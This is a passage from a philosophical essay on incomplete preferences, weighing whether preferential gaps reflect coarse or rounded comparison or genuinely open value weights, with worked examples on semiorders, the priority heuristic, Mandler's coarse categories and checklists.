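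A forum thread, *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, contains a dispute about the first two interpretations. The original poster asks how anyone could compare a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. One respondent proposes counting an agent as indifferent whenever it cannot decide in the time allowed. Completeness then holds for every pair, but the respondent expects any real agent to violate some other axiom. The original poster objects that being unable to decide between two options differs from finding them equally good, and that treating them alike will conflict with transitivity. The job example supports both the respondent and the original poster, since under this proposal the agent's preferences are complete but violate PI-transitivity.

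### The finite-precision reply

John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. A critic of this view, commenting on the post, gives an example with three options: a career as an accountant, the same career with an extra dollar of salary, and a career as a musician. A lottery gives a small chance of the better-paid accounting career and otherwise gives the musician's career. The critic says that someone might reasonably have no preference between this lottery and the original accounting career.

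Another commenter finds the example unconvincing. He replies that any agent that represents its preferences with finite precision will have slightly incomplete preferences of this kind. He says that a version of himself that could represent the value of his options more precisely would be better by his own preferences, but that the improvement may not be worth the effort, because the money he loses through imprecision usually matters little compared with the effort of working out finer preferences.

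In the job example, suppose the exact values of two tied jobs are each equally likely to lie anywhere in the same ten-point band. On average they will differ by 3⅓ points. An agent that chooses between them at random will take the worse one half the time, so it will lose 1⅔ points on average, or about $167 of annual pay. If working out the exact values would cost more than that, the agent does better to toss a coin.

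The commenter overstates the role of finite precision, which does not produce gaps on its own. An agent that rounded everything to the nearest 10 could treat ties as indifference and have complete and transitive preferences. The small-improvement pattern requires uneven precision. But the commenter's main claim still holds. A kitchen scale that rounds to the nearest 10 grams may show the same reading for two bags of flour, even after someone adds a pinch to one of them, although both bags have exact weights.

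The pattern therefore does not refute expected value theory as a standard for evaluating options. In the job example, B is best according to the theory. The agent misses this because it rounds, but it could accept the theory and admit that its own choices fall short. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, likewise treats the theory as a standard for ideally rational choice, and writes that no sensible person recommends explicit calculations for every decision.

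But the job example works because we stipulated the exact values. The critic in the comments accepts that some agents have incomplete preferences only because they haven't bothered to work out the correct completion, but argues that other agents could have no correct completion. Whether the threat of a money pump would lead such an agent to adopt a completion anyway is a separate question.

We also need independent evidence that exact values exist. Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain away any gap by positing a hidden ranking. Carlsmith discusses a similar worry, that we can represent any behaviour as maximising utility. For example, someone who pays a dollar each time to trade an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple could claim to value fruit differently at different times. Carlsmith responds by asking whether the person really has those preferences.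 We can ask the same about a hidden exact ranking of two careers.

### Exact and practical indifference

A second forum exchange involves a similar distinction. In *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, Grilo (2025) defends completeness by arguing that reality forces people to compare, and that someone who donates to one organisation rather than another implies that doing so is at least as good. Anthony DiGiovanni replies that we can't infer from the need to choose whether it is rational to prefer one option strictly, to be exactly indifferent, or neither.

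Grilo then distinguishes exact from practical indifference. If he were exactly indifferent between two outcomes, any improvement to one would make him prefer it. If he is only roughly indifferent, a small enough improvement will leave him "practically indifferent". For example, he compares a dollar with a dollar plus a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of another. He regards the second as clearly better, but the difference is too small for him to care about in practice.

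DiGiovanni answers that a preferential gap is neither kind of indifference. Someone with a gap can fail to respond to a mild improvement without valuing the two options exactly or even roughly equally, and he doesn't see why this wouldn't make sense in principle. Grilo's distinction shows how a person with complete preferences could behave as if she had a gap, but it doesn't show that gaps are impossible, which is what the two disagree about.

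Grilo's example also differs from the careers case because a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a dollar is negligible in any comparison, whereas $1,000 a year is not. If the woman had two otherwise identical offers from law firms, she would take the better-paid one without hesitation. So practical indifference doesn't explain why the raise fails to settle her choice between law and music. If her evaluation is exact, the explanation must be that she compares the two careers coarsely, with an error that is large relative to the raise.

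Nuño Sempere describes people as "low compute agents in a high compute world" and says that some lotteries are so complex that he would have a strong preference between them only after enough time to work through them. He thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes an idealisation of what an agent with vast computing power would value, and that real agents sometimes do best to rely on heuristics. Grilo agrees about heuristics, so they disagree mainly about whether the axioms are self-evident.

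DiGiovanni also suggests a more principled tie-breaker than salary. A person might value total welfare but be unable to rank two donations by it. She could first discard any option that is stochastically dominated, meaning that another option gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of welfare and a higher chance of reaching at least one. She could then choose among the rest on other moral grounds. Her final ranking might be complete even though her ranking by welfare is not. Unlike salary in the job example, these other grounds were not part of the original evaluation.

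### Ignorance of the better option

Regan replies to the small-improvement argument by saying that the woman should merely be uncertain how the careers compare, which also assumes that they have a true ranking. But someone who doesn't know the ranking may be able to calculate perfectly and still lack facts about her future or about what is valuable, whereas the rounding agent may have all the facts it needs and lack only the time or precision to combine them.

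Ignorance alone cannot explain why the woman has no preference. Suppose the legal career is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, and the clarinettist's is certain to be worth 100. She doesn't know which is better, but the two have the same expected value. Now suppose the legal salary rises by a dollar, which adds 0.01 to the career's worth. She still doesn't know which career is better, since the legal one is now worth either 90.01 or 110.01. But its expected value has risen to 100.01, so under expected value theory she should prefer it. She can therefore be uncertain which career is better and still be fully sensitive to small improvements.

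So Regan's reply works better against the argument about value than against the one about preference. It explains why the agent shouldn't assert that the better-paid legal career is better than the clarinettist's. To explain why she doesn't prefer it, the reply needs a further claim, such as that her estimates or probabilities are themselves coarse.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, describe Regan's argument that there is a true ranking. Regan appeals to the requirements of practical reason and defends comparability only for G. E. Moore's sense of "good". Even if he is right about that sense, it doesn't follow that everyone's personal preferences rest on a hidden exact ranking.

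In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang denies that hard cases are cases of ignorance. She argues for parity by elimination, so her conclusion is only as secure as her case against the alternatives. Coarse comparison is one alternative she must rule out, because in the job example one of the three ordinary relations holds, but the agent's verdict doesn't show which.

### Vagueness in "better"

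Broome's appeal to vagueness doesn't require there to be a definite ranking that the woman has failed to find. He also argues that vagueness in "better" rules out true incomparability.

Suppose the lawyer's pay rises gradually from a level at which law is clearly worse than music to one at which it is clearly better. There seems to be no exact salary at which law becomes better. Suppose also that the two careers are incomparable over some range of salaries. Just above this range, there should be salaries at which music is definitely not better than law, but it is indeterminate whether law is better than music. Broome rules this out with his collapsing principle, on which x is better than y if y is not better than x and it is not determinately false that x is better than y. By this principle, law would already be better at those salaries, so they could not be borderline cases. Broome concludes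 that we must give up either the vagueness or the incomparability.

Dorr and colleagues, who also reject incomparability, give a counterexample to the collapsing principle. A sculptor is soldering a new bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and has reached a point where it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. It is therefore indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, and whether the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, so the principle also implies that together they are heavier than the statue. Both conclusions can be true only if part of the crown belongs to the statue and part does not, which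 is absurd.

Dorr and colleagues defend comparability in a different way, by looking at how people reason with comparatives. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds valid. If two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues note that such inferences still sound valid with made-up adjectives, which nobody has any experience with. This counts against the reply that they sound valid only because people usually compare things that are comparable.

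If they are right, either one career is better or the two are equally good, so the three premises about the careers cannot all be true. But it may be indeterminate which of these relations holds. In that case the woman, unlike the rounding agent, could not find the answer by calculating more carefully.

The job example extends Espinoza's objection about vagueness, because coarse comparison of exact values leads to the same three verdicts.

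### When values leave the weights open

Philosophers who reject comparability often start from conflicts between different aspects of an option. Dorr and colleagues quote an example by the philosopher and linguist Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. We regard both abilities as signs of cleverness, but we have no rule for weighing one against the other, so it is unclear who is cleverer.

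We can build a similar case for careers. Suppose a woman scores each career from 0 to 10 on security and on satisfaction. Law gets 9 for security and 3 for satisfaction, and music gets 3 and 9. If she gives security a weight w and satisfaction a weight 1 − w, then

V(law) = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

V(music) = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

Law is better if w is above 0.5, and music is better if it is below. Suppose that everything she cares about determines only that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, music is ahead by 1.2 points, and at 0.6, law is ahead by the same amount. If she strictly prefers a career only when it is better at every weight in this range, she has a gap. A raise that adds 0.1 to the value of law at every weight still leaves it worse than music at 0.4, so the gap remains.

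She produces the same pattern as the rounding agent even if she calculates to ten decimal places. Each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a completion of her preferences, but none is the correct one. It is therefore unclear in her case whether a more precise version of herself would be better by her own preferences. A version with a weight of 0.45 would choose music, and one with a weight of 0.55 would choose law. Both are more precise than she is, and her present values don't favour either.

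Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, makes this point about welfare economics. Some economists try to correct people's inconsistent choices by working out what each person would prefer if she satisfied the axioms of expected-utility theory. Thoma grants for the sake of argument that people ought to satisfy those axioms, but objects that the axioms and a person's fuzzy attitudes may leave open which precise preferences to adopt. Until the person makes her preferences precise, what is good for her by her own lights may be indeterminate. The fallacy is to infer, from the claim that she ought to have an exact ranking, that one already exists for others to measure.

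Vagueness can also arise within a single desire. Thoma considers someone who wants a tasteful flat and doesn't care how tasteful it is beyond that. Replacing one ornate golden door handle doesn't seem enough to make a tacky flat tasteful, but replacing enough fixtures will. Measuring the door handles more exactly would not reveal the point at which the flat becomes tasteful, because the word "tasteful" has no sharp boundary.

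*Why Not Subagents?* offers another case in which more precise comparison doesn't help. Two people share a pizza and will swap toppings only if both prefer the new one. One ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. The other ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Each person has complete preferences, so the gaps in the pair's preferences come from their disagreement. Wentworth argues that the two could gain by agreeing in advance to complete their joint ranking, but this doesn't imply that they already had a hidden one.

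### Does more thought close the gap?

One way to tell a rounding agent from one whose values leave the weights open is to let the agent think for longer. If the rounding agent then works to the nearest 1 instead of the nearest 10, it values both A and A+ at 98 and B at 102, so it prefers B to both. At the nearest 0.1 it still prefers B. The woman with open weights would still have a gap in her preferences, however many decimal places she used.

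The gap could close without revealing a hidden ranking, though. After a month of thought, the woman might settle on a weight of 0.55 and choose law. She may feel that she has discovered what she wanted all along, but she might have settled on 0.45 if she had spent the month with musicians. Reaching the same answer by different routes would be evidence of a hidden ranking. Thoma describes a person who picks the flat with the short commute after an annoying journey, and the one close to nature when the estate agent has beautiful landscapes on the wall, while regarding both influences as irrelevant. If longer thought only makes the woman follow the latest such influence, we have no reason to think it is bringing her closer to an exact ranking.

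An agent's willingness to pay for more thought can also help distinguish coarse comparison from values that leave the weights open. In the job example, an agent that understood its own rounding would pay up to $167 on average to learn the exact values of two tied jobs. An agent that knew that its values left the weights open would have no such reason to pay for a better calculation, though it might pay for advice about which weights to adopt.

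### Does it survive full information?

Suppose the woman could read an accurate account of how her life would go in each career. If she then formed a firm preference, she had probably hesitated because she didn't know the facts. If she still had no preference, ignorance could not fully explain her hesitation.

But more information doesn't remove the limits on computation. Two complete biographies contain far more to weigh than two job descriptions, so a bounded agent might have to compare them even more coarsely. A fair test would also give her unlimited time and precision. In *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, a commenter considers defining a person's true preferences as what she would choose if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. The commenter thinks these idealised choices could be defined so that completeness holds, though nobody knows how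 to compute them. But that definition would assume the answer, because different ways of idealising the same person might lead to different choices.

No one can run the full test on a human. It is easier with software, as the same commenter notes, because we may be able to read the code that compares the options. A program's gaps are due to coarse comparison if it stores exact values and rounds them before comparing, but not if it stores a range of weights and requires an option to be better under every weight in that range.

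### How large an improvement does it absorb?

The rounding agent can ignore only small improvements. Job A, at 98 points, ties with B until a raise brings it to 105, which rounds up to 110. So the agent ignores any raise below $700, even though A becomes better than B once the raise exceeds $400. A raise of $1,000 or more to one job breaks any tie, because the bands are ten points wide.

This suggests comparing the size of an improvement that fails to create a preference with the size of the agent's errors elsewhere. If someone reliably picks the better of two very different jobs when they differ in value by $5,000 a year, coarse comparison of the same kind cannot explain why she ignores a $20,000 raise. De Sousa's example is therefore awkward for the finite-precision reply. His character has no preference between her virtue and $1,000, or between her virtue and $1,500. If her virtue had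 an exact price, that price would differ from at least one of these sums by $250 or more, and she would have to miss the difference. That is a large error relative to the sums involved, though perhaps a believable one for something she has never tried to price.

However, one wide gap on its own fits either explanation, since people may also make larger errors when they compare very different things. With open weights, the gap narrows as the options become more alike. If law scored 6 for security and 5 for satisfaction, and music scored 5 and 6, an improvement worth more than 0.2 points would close the gap, compared with 1.2 points before. A coarse comparer whose errors grow with the differences between options would show a similar change. Threshold models of choice describe such errors precisely, and experiments can measure them.

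Another commenter under Wentworth's post thinks that gaps matter little, because an agent with gaps only lacks a rule for breaking ties when it is already nearly indifferent. This is right for the rounding agent, which loses less than ten points however it breaks a tie. It is less convincing for the woman with open weights. Her tie-breaker may determine whether she spends her life in court or in an orchestra, and she has no exact values to show that the difference between them is small.

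Coarse comparison also casts doubt on the principle behind Chang's argument about Mozart and Michelangelo. In the version that *Value Relations* describes, no small improvement in a single respect can make comparable items incomparable. The rounding agent's verdicts don't follow this principle. A job worth 94.99 rounds to 90, so the agent ranks it below B. A one-dollar raise brings the job to 95, which rounds to 100, and the agent no longer has a verdict. This isn't a counterexample to Chang's principle, which is about value, not verdicts. But if we find the principle plausible because of how our own comparisons seem to behave, we should trust it less once we know those comparisons are coarse.

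### Which gaps are only coarse judgements?

The finite-precision reply is strongest where an agent already knows how much of one thing they would trade for another and lacks only the time to work out the comparisons. Sempere's complicated lotteries are a good example, at least if he can already rank the outcomes. A tenant may be in the same position if she knows how much an hour of commuting and a square metre of space are worth to her, but has forty flats to compare by tomorrow. With more time, she should be able to rank the flats she couldn't rank before, and reach the same ranking on each attempt. Until then, only small changes in rent should leave a comparison unsettled.

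The two careers are harder to classify. A $1,000 raise is small enough that a coarse comparison could easily miss it. But if the woman has spent years thinking about both lives, knows them well and still has no preference, lack of time is a less plausible explanation. She might be unable to combine so many considerations however long she tries, or she might have no settled weights to combine them with, and we can't tell which from her choices alone.

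Expected value theory could still be the right standard for her even if her weights are open. But it would then require her to adopt a ranking that her present values don't determine, and a defender of the theory would have to say why she should. The rounding agent has an obvious reason to want more precision, since more precision would get it better jobs by its own standards. She would need a different reason, such as a risk of losing by her own standards if she leaves her weights open.

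## Which heuristics order options consistently?

The agent that rounds job values would have satisfied both axioms if it had rounded every job's value and compared only the rounded values. Many other rules that take little computation satisfy them too. How coarsely the agent evaluates options matters less than whether it scores each option separately or compares options pair by pair.

### Separate scores

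An agent has complete and transitive preferences if it gives each option x a number s(x) that doesn't depend on the other options, and weakly prefers x to y exactly when s(x) ≥ s(y).

- Completeness: for any two options, s(x) ≥ s(y) or s(y) ≥ s(x).
- Transitivity: if s(x) ≥ s(y) and s(y) ≥ s(z), then s(x) ≥ s(z).

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds however they are produced. A tenant can give each flat one to five stars, go by commuting time alone, or count how many of her ten wishes a flat meets. She needs to look at each flat only once, but its score must stay fixed. If she scores each flat relative to the others she saw that day, the same flat may get 8 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, and her rankings from different days may not combine into one consistent ranking.

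Like any ranking by a single number, separate scoring cannot produce the small-improvement pattern. If a raise is too small to change the legal career's score, the agent is indifferent between that career with the raise and without it. This is common when scores are coarse, so the agent satisfies both completeness and transitivity by ignoring obvious improvements.

An agent who grades options on any finite scale will miss some improvements if the series of options is long enough. If there are k grades and k + 1 options, each better than the last, two of the options must share a grade. If the grades never fall as the options improve, two neighbours in the series must share one. For example, a tenant who rates flats from one to five stars will miss at least one improvement in any series of six flats, each better than the last.

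Ranking lotteries by coarse scores can also violate the independence axiom. Suppose an agent rounds expected values to the nearest 10. It prefers a prize worth 106 to one worth 104, because it rounds the first to 110 and the second to 100. If each prize is replaced with a coin flip between that prize and nothing, the expected values are 53 and 52. Both round to 50, so the agent is indifferent, but independence requires it to prefer the coin flip for the better prize. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but it does not maximise expected utility.

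The agent could avoid this by rounding the values of the prizes before averaging, and leaving the averages unrounded. If it valued the prizes at exactly 110 and 100, the coin flips would be worth 55 and 50. Its preferences would then satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, with a coarse utility function. But it would have to do exact arithmetic with probabilities, which may be the work it was trying to avoid.

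### Thresholds for noticing a difference

The coffee drinker who can't taste small differences in sugar compares two cups instead of grading each one, and prefers one only if the difference is large enough. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave axioms for a class of such preferences and showed that they are substantially equivalent to a utility theory with just-noticeable differences.

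Suppose three options are worth 0, 4 and 8, and the agent prefers one option to another only if it is better by more than 5. The agent prefers 8 to 0, but is indifferent between 0 and 4 and between 4 and 8. As with the coffee drinker, transitivity of indifference and PI-transitivity both fail. Strict preference is still transitive, because if x is better than y by more than 5 and y is better than z by more than 5, then x is better than z by more than 10.

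Luce called a relation of this kind a semiorder. Drechsler, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2013), in *Axiomatizing bounded rationality*, restate his definition. The agent never strictly prefers an option to itself, and two conditions hold for any options a, b, c and d:

- If a ≻ b and c ≻ d, then a ≻ d or c ≻ b.
- If a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ d or d ≻ c.

A fixed threshold satisfies both conditions. In the first, if b is at least as good as d, a is noticeably better than d. If d is better than b, c is noticeably better than b. In the second, a and c are more than two thresholds apart, so d cannot be within one threshold of both.

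The agent can often work out the finer order from its coarse comparisons. Luce's method, which Drechsler and colleagues also use, is to compare both options with a third. The coffee drinker cannot tell a cup with no sugar from a cup with one grain. But a cup with 200 grains tastes sweeter to her than the unsweetened cup, and no different from the one-grain cup. She can infer that the unsweetened cup has less sugar than the one-grain cup, and so rank the two even though they taste the same to her.

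A taster whose verdicts are intransitive can still order the cups consistently if she has, for each pair, a third cup that separates them, and if her sensitivity stays the same from one sip to the next. The first condition may fail for a tenant comparing three flats, who may have no third flat that separates the other two.

### Rules that use several attributes

Strict preference cannot cycle when the agent applies a threshold to a single attribute, but it can when there are two attributes. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) describes a model by Tversky in which the agent checks the attributes in a fixed order and decides by the first one on which the options differ by more than a threshold.

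Suppose three options score (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1) on two attributes. An agent compares any two of them by the first attribute if they differ on it by more than 1, and by the second attribute otherwise.

| Pair | Difference on first attribute | Attribute that decides | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,3) and (2,2) | 1 | Second | (1,3) |
| (2,2) and (3,1) | 1 | Second | (2,2) |
| (3,1) and (1,3) | 2 | First | (3,1) |

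The agent strictly prefers (1,3) to (2,2), (2,2) to (3,1), and (3,1) to (1,3). These preferences form a cycle, so even strict preference is not transitive. Tversky found people whose choices formed such cycles.

The agent could avoid the cycle without being any more precise. Suppose that, before comparing any options, it sorts the first attribute into a lower band (1 and 2) and an upper band (3 and 4). It then ranks options by band, and by the second attribute within each band. This puts (3,1) first, (1,3) second and (2,2) third. An option's position no longer depends on what the agent compares it with. But the boundary between the bands is arbitrary. On the first attribute, the agent treats 1 and 2 as the same but 2 and 3 as different, although both pairs differ by one.

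Drechsler and colleagues study a related rule for choosing between gambles, the priority heuristic. For gambles that can't lose money, it works as follows.

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain in either gamble, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 0.1, take the gamble with the lower probability.
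3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The priority heuristic reproduces a well-known violation of independence. The economist Maurice Allais compared 100 million for certain with a gamble that pays 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. Most people take the certain 100 million. But most also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million, and no expected-utility maximiser could have both preferences. The heuristic settles the first choice at step 1, because the minimum gains differ by 100 million, which exceeds the threshold of 50 million. In the second choice, the minimum gains are both zero and their probabilities, 0.90 and 0.89, are too close to matter, so the heuristic selects the gamble with the larger prize.

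The rule can also produce cycles. Consider three gambles that pay nothing if they lose.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $50 | $20.00 |
| B | 34% | $55 | $18.70 |
| C | 28% | $60 | $16.80 |

The chances for A and B differ by only 6 percentage points, so the agent takes B for its larger prize. It takes C over B for the same reason. But the chances for A and C differ by 12 points, so it takes A over C. Drechsler and colleagues therefore assume in their axioms that weak preference is complete but not that it is transitive.

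Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), who developed the priority heuristic, report that it correctly predicted the majority choice in 87% of 260 pairs of gambles, compared with 77% for cumulative prospect theory, a leading rival. The heuristic had no such advantage when one gamble's expected value was more than twice the other's. Still, the result makes it plausible that people use rules of this kind when options have similar expected values.

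An even simpler method is to count attributes and prefer the option that is ahead on more of them. The mathematician Kenneth May studied such majorities in the 1950s. This method can also produce a cycle of strict preferences. Cailloux and Destercke gave an example when they corrected their earlier assumption that the relations in a more complex model were always transitive. Their options are (2,0,1), (1,2,0) and (0,1,2). The first beats the second on the first and third attributes, the second beats the third on the first and second, and the third beats the first on the second and third.

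If the shopper applied the same rule to the Christmas ornaments, noticing every difference and counting colours, she would prefer box 2 to box 1, box 3 to box 2 and box 1 to box 3. This reverses the cycle she produced when she missed one-point differences, although the boxes and her tastes are the same.

Counting the attributes on which an option is better ignores how far ahead it is, so a cycle can do more harm than in Cailloux and Destercke's example, where the three options have equal totals. If we change the first option to (9,0,1), it still loses to (0,1,2) by two attributes to one, although its total is 10 and the other's is 3.

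One remedy is a veto. In a simplified version of the ELECTRE III method, which Cailloux and Destercke describe, x is at least as good as y if it does at least as well on two of the three attributes and does not trail by 2 or more on any. This makes (0,0,2) and (1,1,0) incomparable, because the first does at least as well on only one attribute and the second trails by 2 on the third.

In the cycle above, each winner trails the loser by 2 on one attribute, so the veto replaces all three strict preferences with gaps. This removes the cycle but makes the agent's preferences incomplete. If we halve every score, however, no option trails another by 2 and the cycle returns.

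### Noise and refusal

Cailloux and Destercke quote Tversky's observation that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often don't choose the same one every time, even when their tastes haven't changed systematically. A common model of this adds a random error to each comparison.

Whether the errors produce cycles depends on when they occur. Suppose an agent has three equally good options. If it makes one noisy estimate of each option's value and keeps it, its judgments are transitive, however bad the estimates are. If it makes new estimates for every pair, each comparison is like a separate coin toss. Two of the eight possible sets of judgments on the three pairs are cycles, so the agent will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Saving the first estimate of each option would prevent this with almost no extra effort.

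Cycles are rarer when the options differ in value. Suppose x is better than y and y is better than z. The agent judges each pair independently, and is right 90% of the time about neighbouring options and 98% of the time about x and z. The chance of a cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.98, or about 2.6%. So an occasional cycle is weak evidence that the agent lacks a consistent evaluation of the options.

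If the errors are equally likely to favour either option, the agent chooses the better option at least half the time. An observer who records which option the agent chooses more often will then get a complete and transitive order in the long run, even if some individual choices form cycles.

Noise can also hide a small improvement. Suppose two jobs are equally good, and the error in the comparison follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A raise worth 0.01 points in one job increases the chance that the agent picks it from 50% to about 50.08%. An observer would need well over a million choices to detect this change reliably, and with far fewer could wrongly conclude that the raise had no effect.

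An agent may instead decline to compare options when the difference is too small to discern. If the options have values 0, 4 and 8 and the agent can't discern differences smaller than 5, it prefers 8 to 0 and doesn't rank the other two pairs. As with rounding, leaving close pairs unranked instead of treating them as indifferent makes the agent's preferences incomplete but transitive.

An agent that can't compare two options but has to choose between them may look merely inconsistent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows this for people whose choices train an AI system. Developers commonly ask people which of two language model answers they prefer, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who finds them incomparable and picks at random may reverse her choice when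 she sees the same pair again. A system that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the reversal as an effect of her limited rationality, although her real preferences may contain no contradiction.

With enough data, one could sometimes tell a noisy comparison from a refusal followed by a coin toss. As one option improves, a noisy comparer will choose it a little more often with each improvement. An agent that can't discern differences below a fixed limit will choose it half the time until the difference reaches that limit, and always after that. If the limit varies, the two patterns will look much more alike.

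### Why two categories may be enough

Mandler (2018) argues in *Coarse, efficient decision-making* that coarse categories lead to consistent preferences, and that they can be the best choice even for an agent that could use finer ones.

In his example, a person sorts films into four categories by genre, three by type of director and two by actors. These criteria distinguish 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 types of film. To use them, she must judge which category is better in 6 pairs of genres, 3 pairs of director types and 1 pair of actor types, a total of 10 judgements. Comparing every pair of the 24 types directly would take 276.

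Mandler then asks which criteria make a given number of distinctions at the lowest cost. Suppose an agent wants to distinguish nine types of film. She could use two criteria with three categories each, or four criteria with two categories each, which can distinguish up to sixteen types. If c(e) is the cost of a criterion with e categories, the four binary criteria cost less when 4c(2) < 2c(3), that is, when a three-category criterion costs more than twice as much as a binary one.

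His theorem generalises this comparison. All efficient sets of criteria are binary if and only if

c(e) > c(2) × ⌈log₂ e⌉ for every e > 2,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The right-hand side is the cost of the binary criteria that could replace a criterion with e categories. If a binary criterion costs 1, a criterion with three or four categories must cost more than 2, and one with five to eight must cost more than 3. The cost of each extra category can therefore fall towards zero without making fine criteria worthwhile. In a shorter account, Mandler (2016), in *The optimality of coarse categories in decision-making and information storage*, shows that the same condition determines when binary digits are the cheapest way to store a number.

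The condition is less mild than it looks. Mandler suggests a cost function of the form

c(e) = a(e − 1) + b·e(e − 1)/2 + d,

where a is the cost of sorting options into one more category, b is the cost of judging which of two categories is better, and d is the cost of finding a relevant attribute and deciding how much weight to give it. For e = 3, the condition reduces to b > d, and if b > d it also holds for every larger e. So binary criteria are always best only if finding and weighting a new attribute costs less than a single judgement about two categories. This seems doubtful for an unfamiliar choice. A tenant can see at once that quiet is better than noisy, but it may take her much longer to realise that noise matters and to decide how it compares with the commute.

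Mandler acknowledges that a high discovery cost can make finer criteria efficient. He proves a weaker result that covers such cases and also allows criteria to differ in value. If costs rise fast enough as categories are added, no efficient criterion has more than a fixed number of categories, however many distinctions the agent wants to make. This still supports coarse criteria, but not binary ones in particular.

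The link with rationality depends on each criterion having exactly two categories. Suppose a tenant compares flats by a weighted vote in which each criterion votes for the flat in its better category, or abstains if both flats are in the same one. Although she compares flats in pairs, she could get the same result by scoring each flat separately, with w points for each criterion of weight w on which it is in the better category. On any criterion, the vote between two flats equals the difference between their points. One flat therefore wins the vote exactly when its total is higher, so her preferences are complete and transitive.

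The proof fails with three categories because the votes no longer add up along a chain. If a criterion puts x in the top category, y in the middle and z at the bottom, x gets one vote against y and y gets one against z, but x gets only one against z, not two. Majorities over (2,0,1), (1,2,0) and (0,1,2) can therefore cycle. If the agent instead checks only whether each score is at least 1, every option passes on two attributes and all three tie.

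Mandler extends the result beyond weighted votes. The extended result requires the agent to choose any option that beats or ties every alternative in pairwise comparison and to aggregate its criteria according to three axioms.

- If one set of criteria defeats another over some pair of options, it defeats the same set over every pair.
- If two sets of criteria with no members in common each defeat an opposing set, together they defeat both opposing sets combined.
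- Removing the same criteria from both sides doesn't change the winner.

The axioms allow a rule that counts how many of the important criteria favour each option and, if there is a tie, does the same with a less important group. They exclude rules under which different criteria control different pairs. For example, if the criteria divide in the same way over two pairs of flats, a rule cannot let commuting time decide one pair and size decide the other.

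Mandler also assumes that the effort a set of criteria requires is the sum of the effort each requires alone, although learning about genres might make it easier to classify directors. More importantly, he assumes that the agent's ranking of categories fits its goals. The main theorem measures benefit by the number of distinctions, so a trivial distinction counts for as much as a vital one.

One of his examples does measure the benefit in utility. Suppose an agent chooses between two options whose value on some attribute is equally likely to lie anywhere from −½ to ½. Choosing at random would give it 0 on average, and perfect discrimination would give it about 0.167. With two equal categories it would average 0.125, which is three-quarters of the possible gain. Three categories would raise the average to 0.148, and four to 0.156.

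### Checklists

A checklist is a list of desirable properties in order of priority. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) describes a used-car buyer who uses one to choose without comparing any two cars directly. He sets a maximum price, then asks for a manual transmission, a sports car and an Italian make. At each step he drops the cars that lack the property. If all the remaining cars lack it, he keeps them and moves on to the next property.

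Mandler and colleagues prove that anyone who chooses by a fixed checklist chooses as if maximising a complete and transitive preference. Each option can be written as a binary number, with a 1 for each property it has and a 0 for each one it lacks, in the order of the checklist. The agent chooses the available option with the largest number. Each option's number is a score that doesn't depend on the other options, although the agent never calculates it.

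They illustrate this with eight options, numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), and three properties.

| Property | Options that have it |
|---|---|
| First | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Second | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Third | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Suppose options 3, 5 and 6 are available. Option 3 lacks the first property, so the agent eliminates it. Neither 5 nor 6 has the second property, so both remain. Option 5 lacks the third property, so the agent eliminates it and chooses 6, the best of the three. Each further property doubles the number of levels the agent can distinguish, so with twenty properties it can distinguish more than a million.

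Conversely, any agent with finitely many levels of preference could make the same choices with a short checklist. An agent with infinitely many levels could also use a checklist, though possibly an endless one, if it maximises a utility function and always chooses from a finite set. It would still reach its decision after finitely many steps. For example, the checklist could include the property "utility of at least q" for every fraction q. Any two different utilities have a fraction between them, so some property on the list will separate the options.

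A checklist can allow for trade-offs, even though an earlier property always overrides a later one, because a single property can itself reflect a trade-off. For example, one property could be "commute under forty minutes, or under sixty with a garden". Mandler and colleagues treat any set of options as a property, which is why checklists can reproduce so many preferences.

This freedom also weakens the claim that checklists are quick. In their theorem, Mandler and colleagues count the properties but not the effort needed to check them. A tenant may have to work out a flat's overall value before checking whether it is in the top half of all flats by that value. Mandler and colleagues recognise a related problem with a medical checklist, under which a child with pneumonia should get an antibiotic only if the fever has lasted at least two days and the child is at least three years old. The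 two steps could be combined into a single artificial property, but doctors would find it harder to use. The theorem shows that a short checklist exists for a given set of preferences, but does not show that a bounded agent could find or apply it.

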